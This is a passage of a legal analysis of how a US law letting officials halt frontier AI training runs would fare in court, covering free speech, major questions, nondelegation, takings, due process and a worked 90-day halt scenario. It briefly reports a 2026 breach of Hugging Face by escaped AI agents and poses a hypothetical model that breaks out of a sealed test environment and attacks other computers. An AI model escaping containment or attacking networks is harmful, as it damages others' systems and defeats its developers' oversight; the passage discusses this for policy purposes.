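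The government could still lose if it gave the wrong reason for an order. An order to stop training a model because its output was critical of the President would be censorship, regardless of how the statute labeled it.

### Evidence of harm since September 2025

Mark and Scher wrote in September 2025 that there had been "no demonstration of AI destruction". They thought this would make a restraint on research hard to defend in court, whereas judges in a nuclear case knew what a bomb could do. The evidence is now better, but it supports some measures much more than others.

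The July 2026 breach of Hugging Face is the most useful incident for the government, because a judge could no longer call the harm from escaped agents conjectural. It supports an order to stop a similar test or to pause training until the developer has repaired its safeguards. But the government would still need evidence about the particular model at issue, because one company's failure does not prove that another company's model is dangerous.

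The breach also gives some support to a ban on releasing weights. OpenAI could contain its agents because it controlled the model, and no company could have done so if thousands of strangers had been running their own copies. The breach gives very little support to a ban on publishing research, because the break-in at Hugging Face did not result from anyone reading a paper.

The June dispute over Anthropic's models is weaker evidence. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, calls the hacking ability of Anthropic's Mythos model unprecedented, but says that whether the export order was wise depends on whose account of the flaw behind it one believes. The government lifted the controls after 18 days, and a company's lawyer would cite that if officials claimed that the same kind of flaw threatened catastrophe.

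The evidence now probably meets the *Junger* standard for at least some orders against running or training a model. It falls well short of the Pentagon Papers standard, because no incident has shown that publishing a research paper would surely cause immediate and irreparable damage.

### A clear grant of power from Congress

The Supreme Court decided *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022) under the major questions doctrine, which requires clear authorization from Congress. The Environmental Protection Agency had argued that its power to choose the "best system of emission reduction" for power plants allowed it to move electricity generation from coal to gas, wind and solar. The Court concluded that such a large change to the energy market required much clearer statutory language.

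Mark and Scher have no doubt that regulating AI models would count as a major question, and note that private investment in AI passed $100 billion in 2024. The tariff ruling of February 2026 strengthens their case for new legislation, because a majority of the justices again refused to read a huge power into a statute's general wording.

A second difficulty comes from *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024), in which the Supreme Court told judges to decide for themselves what a statute means. For the previous forty years, courts had usually accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. If a halt law covered "deployed" models, officials could no longer expect a court to accept their view that the word included internal use. But Congress can still expressly leave a decision to an agency, for example by letting it set a compute threshold within stated limits. A judge then asks whether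 the agency stayed within those limits and reasoned sensibly.

A clear statute largely answers both objections. If Congress expressly authorizes a named official to order a private developer to stop a training run, no court needs to ask whether Congress meant to grant that power. Bullock makes a similar point about the Great American AI Act, a draft that Obernolte and Trahan circulated before they introduced the FRONTIER Act. Under that draft, auditors could find a developer's precautions inadequate, but it was unclear what would happen next. He wanted a "clear statutory enforcement hook" because courts have been skeptical of agencies that fill such gaps themselves.

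The nondelegation rule stops Congress from handing over its own power to make laws, so a statute that gives an official discretion must also give that official an "intelligible principle" to follow. This test is usually easy to meet. When the Supreme Court upheld a telephone and internet subsidy program in 2025, it had not struck down a federal law on this ground since 1935. A power to stop "any AI the secretary considers harmful" would be clear but would still invite a challenge, because the wording does not specify the kind or degree of harm. A list of dangers, a required level of risk and a time limit should be enough.

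Agency rules also take time to issue. Mark and Scher estimate up to 90 days for the White House to review a proposed rule, 30 to 60 days for public comment, and up to 90 more for a final review, for a total of up to 240 days. On Epoch AI's central estimate, the computation needed for a given model would halve in about that time. An order against one company would normally avoid this process because it is not a general rule. But a halt law that depended on new rules for its basic definitions could be useless for most of its first year, so Congress should put working definitions in the statute and exempt urgent updates from the usual reviews.

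In *Youngstown Sheet & Tube v. Sawyer* (1952), the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 against a president who had acted without Congress. During the Korean War, Truman feared that a strike would cut off steel for weapons, so he ordered his commerce secretary to take over most of the country's steel mills. No statute allowed this, and Congress had considered and rejected such a power in 1947. The ruling came less than eight weeks after the seizure.

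Later courts have usually followed Justice Robert Jackson's concurrence in Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer (1952). Jackson thought a president's power is strongest when Congress has authorized the action, weakest when Congress has opposed it, and uncertain when Congress has been silent. A president who halted a domestic training run today would be in the uncertain category at best. With a halt statute, the same order would start from the strongest position. The FRONTIER Act would also weaken some later orders, because a president who bypassed its emergency section and used another law for the same purpose would be acting against the will of Congress.

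### When a halt becomes a taking

The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay for private property it takes. If the government seized a developer's chips or took over its data center, it would almost certainly owe compensation. The Atomic Energy Act provided for compensation in similar cases. An order to stop is different because the company would keep its property and lose only some uses of it.

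Courts judge most limits on the use of property under *Penn Central v. New York City* (1978). They consider how much the owner lost, whether the rule upset reasonable expectations behind the investment, and what kind of action the government took. They weigh these factors without a set formula, and owners usually lose. An owner has a stronger case against a physical seizure than against a general rule to protect the public.

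Two cases about temporary bans favor the government. During World War II, an order in force for more than two years closed most American gold mines to free miners and equipment for more useful work. In *United States v. Central Eureka Mining* (1958), the Supreme Court held that the government owed the owners nothing because it had never taken possession of the mines. The justices gave the war considerable weight, so a peacetime halt would be less secure. In *Tahoe-Sierra v. Tahoe Regional Planning Agency* (2002), the Court held that a 32-month ban on building near Lake Tahoe was not automatically a taking, but added that a ban of more than a year might deserve special skepticism.

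Trade secrets raise a different problem, because an inspection, unlike a halt, might expose them. The leading case is *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984). Monsanto had to give the government its safety data to sell pesticides, and the government could use the data when considering competitors' products and disclose some of it to the public. The Supreme Court held that trade secrets are property, but that Monsanto's right to payment depended on the law in force when it submitted the data. From 1972 to 1978 the law guaranteed confidentiality, so using or disclosing data submitted then could be a taking. After 1978 the law specified how the government could use and disclose the data, so companies that still applied had no reasonable expectation of secrecy beyond those terms.

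Congress might not defeat a takings claim merely by warning AI developers that officials may share their weights and methods. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), the Court said that selling raisins was not a special benefit that the government could trade for a farmer's property, and distinguished *Monsanto* as a case about dangerous pesticides. Developers would argue that their models, like raisins, are ordinary goods rather than dangerous products. It would be safer to promise secrecy and keep that promise, especially if a federal AI project might want to use the same methods.

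### Notice and a hearing

Due process normally requires notice, a hearing and an impartial decision-maker before the government deprives someone of property. Mark and Scher discuss this under the Fourteenth Amendment, which applies to the states, but the Fifth Amendment imposes much the same duty on the federal government. Courts weigh the importance of the private interest, the risk of a mistake and the burden of a fuller procedure.

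A developer must first show that it has a legally protected interest, which requires more than a hope of being allowed to continue. Mark and Scher doubt that courts would recognize an interest in a model that does not exist yet, though money already spent on it could make a judge more sympathetic. They advise Congress to specify when a developer's right begins and to let licenses expire unless renewed, so that no company can claim a permanent right to train.

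The government can act in an emergency before it holds a hearing. The Supreme Court allowed officials to destroy spoiled food first and let the owner sue afterward in *North American Cold Storage v. Chicago* (1908). A closer example is *Hodel v. Virginia Surface Mining* (1981), where the Court upheld a law that let inspectors stop a mine at once if it threatened public safety. The mine's owner could ask for temporary relief and get an answer within five days.

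The hearing has to come soon, but a wait of several weeks can be acceptable. In *FDIC v. Mallen* (1988), regulators had suspended a bank president after a grand jury indicted him. The Court accepted a law that gave them up to 90 days to decide whether to lift the suspension. The indictment mattered because it showed that someone other than the regulator had found good reason to act. A test by an independent laboratory could serve the same purpose in an AI case.

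Secret evidence is a greater danger to the government's case. In *Ralls v. Committee on Foreign Investment* (2014), the federal appeals court in Washington held that a Chinese-owned company ordered to give up wind farms near a Navy site had a right to see and answer the unclassified evidence, even though the President had acted on national security grounds. Bullock complains that Anthropic got no due process before the June 2026 order. If the government had defended that order in federal court in Washington, *Ralls* would have been an awkward precedent.

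### A 90-day halt

In the earlier example, a company rents 50,000 chips at $2 an hour for an 87-day training run. On day 40 it tests a saved copy of the model, which breaks out of a sealed environment and attacks other computers on the test network. A national laboratory repeats the test and gets the same result. The company wants to continue training and fix the problem later. Under a statute that expressly covers training, an official orders the company to stop training for 90 days and to use the model only for safety testing.

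The speech claim would probably fail, because the official based the order on what the model did, and the order leaves everyone free to talk about it. If the official also forbade the company's researchers to publish a paper about the test, a judge might well suspend that ban within days, and would have some reason to wonder whether the government was hiding something.

The company would next point out that its competitors are still training. In *Village of Willowbrook v. Olech* (2000), the Supreme Court allowed a single property owner to claim unequal treatment, but the owner has to show that the government had no rational reason for the difference in treatment. The company's failed test would give the government a rational reason, but that defense would be weak if a competitor's model had failed the same test and officials had done nothing.

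The company's largest direct loss would be rent on idle chips:

50,000 chips × $2 × 24 hours × 90 days = $216 million

This is slightly more than the cost of the whole run. If the order lets the company use the chips for other work, or rent them out at three quarters of the price, the loss falls to $54 million. For a company worth $20 billion, that is about 0.3 percent of its value, compared with about 1.1 percent if the chips sit idle. The company also keeps its partly trained weights and can resume training on day 91.

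The company's better argument is that a competitor might release a similar model during the halt and take most of the customers. A judge would have to decide whether to compare that loss with the value of the whole company or of this one model. That choice could decide the case, but lost future profits are hard to prove, and the company knew of the halt law before it began work on the model. The government would probably owe nothing for the first 90 days. After three renewals, the halt would have lasted 360 days, close to the length at which the Court has suggested that judges should be more skeptical.

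Due process would allow the official to act before a hearing, because the model might do real damage while a long hearing went on. The company should get the test results at once and a hearing within about ten days. A decision by day 30 would be well within the time the Court accepted in *Mallen*. The company could still ask a judge on the first day to suspend the order, but that request would be hard to win because the company's own test and the national laboratory's had produced matching results.

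### Drafting choices that would improve its chances

The most valuable choice is to name the power in plain words and limit it in the same sentence. For example:

> The Secretary may order a developer to stop training a covered model for up to 90 days if test results or other records show a substantial risk that continuing would cause a listed harm before an ordinary hearing could end. The order takes effect when the developer receives it. It may not forbid anyone to publish or discuss research.

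The first sentence addresses the major questions doctrine and supplies the principle that the nondelegation rule requires. The last sentence removes most of the speech objection. If Congress also wants to control publication, it should do so in a separate part of the law and state that each part stands if a court strikes down the other. The *Bernstein* majority refused to edit the export rules line by line to save the lawful parts, so the government lost more of them than it might have.

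The statute should also give the developer a hearing before a judge within days of the order, and require the government to prove its case with evidence that the developer or its cleared lawyers can see. This would slow officials down a little, but only after the training run has stopped. These protections matter most when the government blocks a release of weights, because a court might otherwise strike down the power altogether.

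Compensation questions are easier to settle in advance. The order should let the developer keep its chips for other work and keep its weights under seal, because the government is most likely to owe compensation if it seizes property. The statute should also let a developer sue for compensation if a halt turns out to be a taking. In *Monsanto* the Court held that an owner who can sue for compensation generally cannot block the taking, so a judge could award the developer compensation without letting the training run resume.
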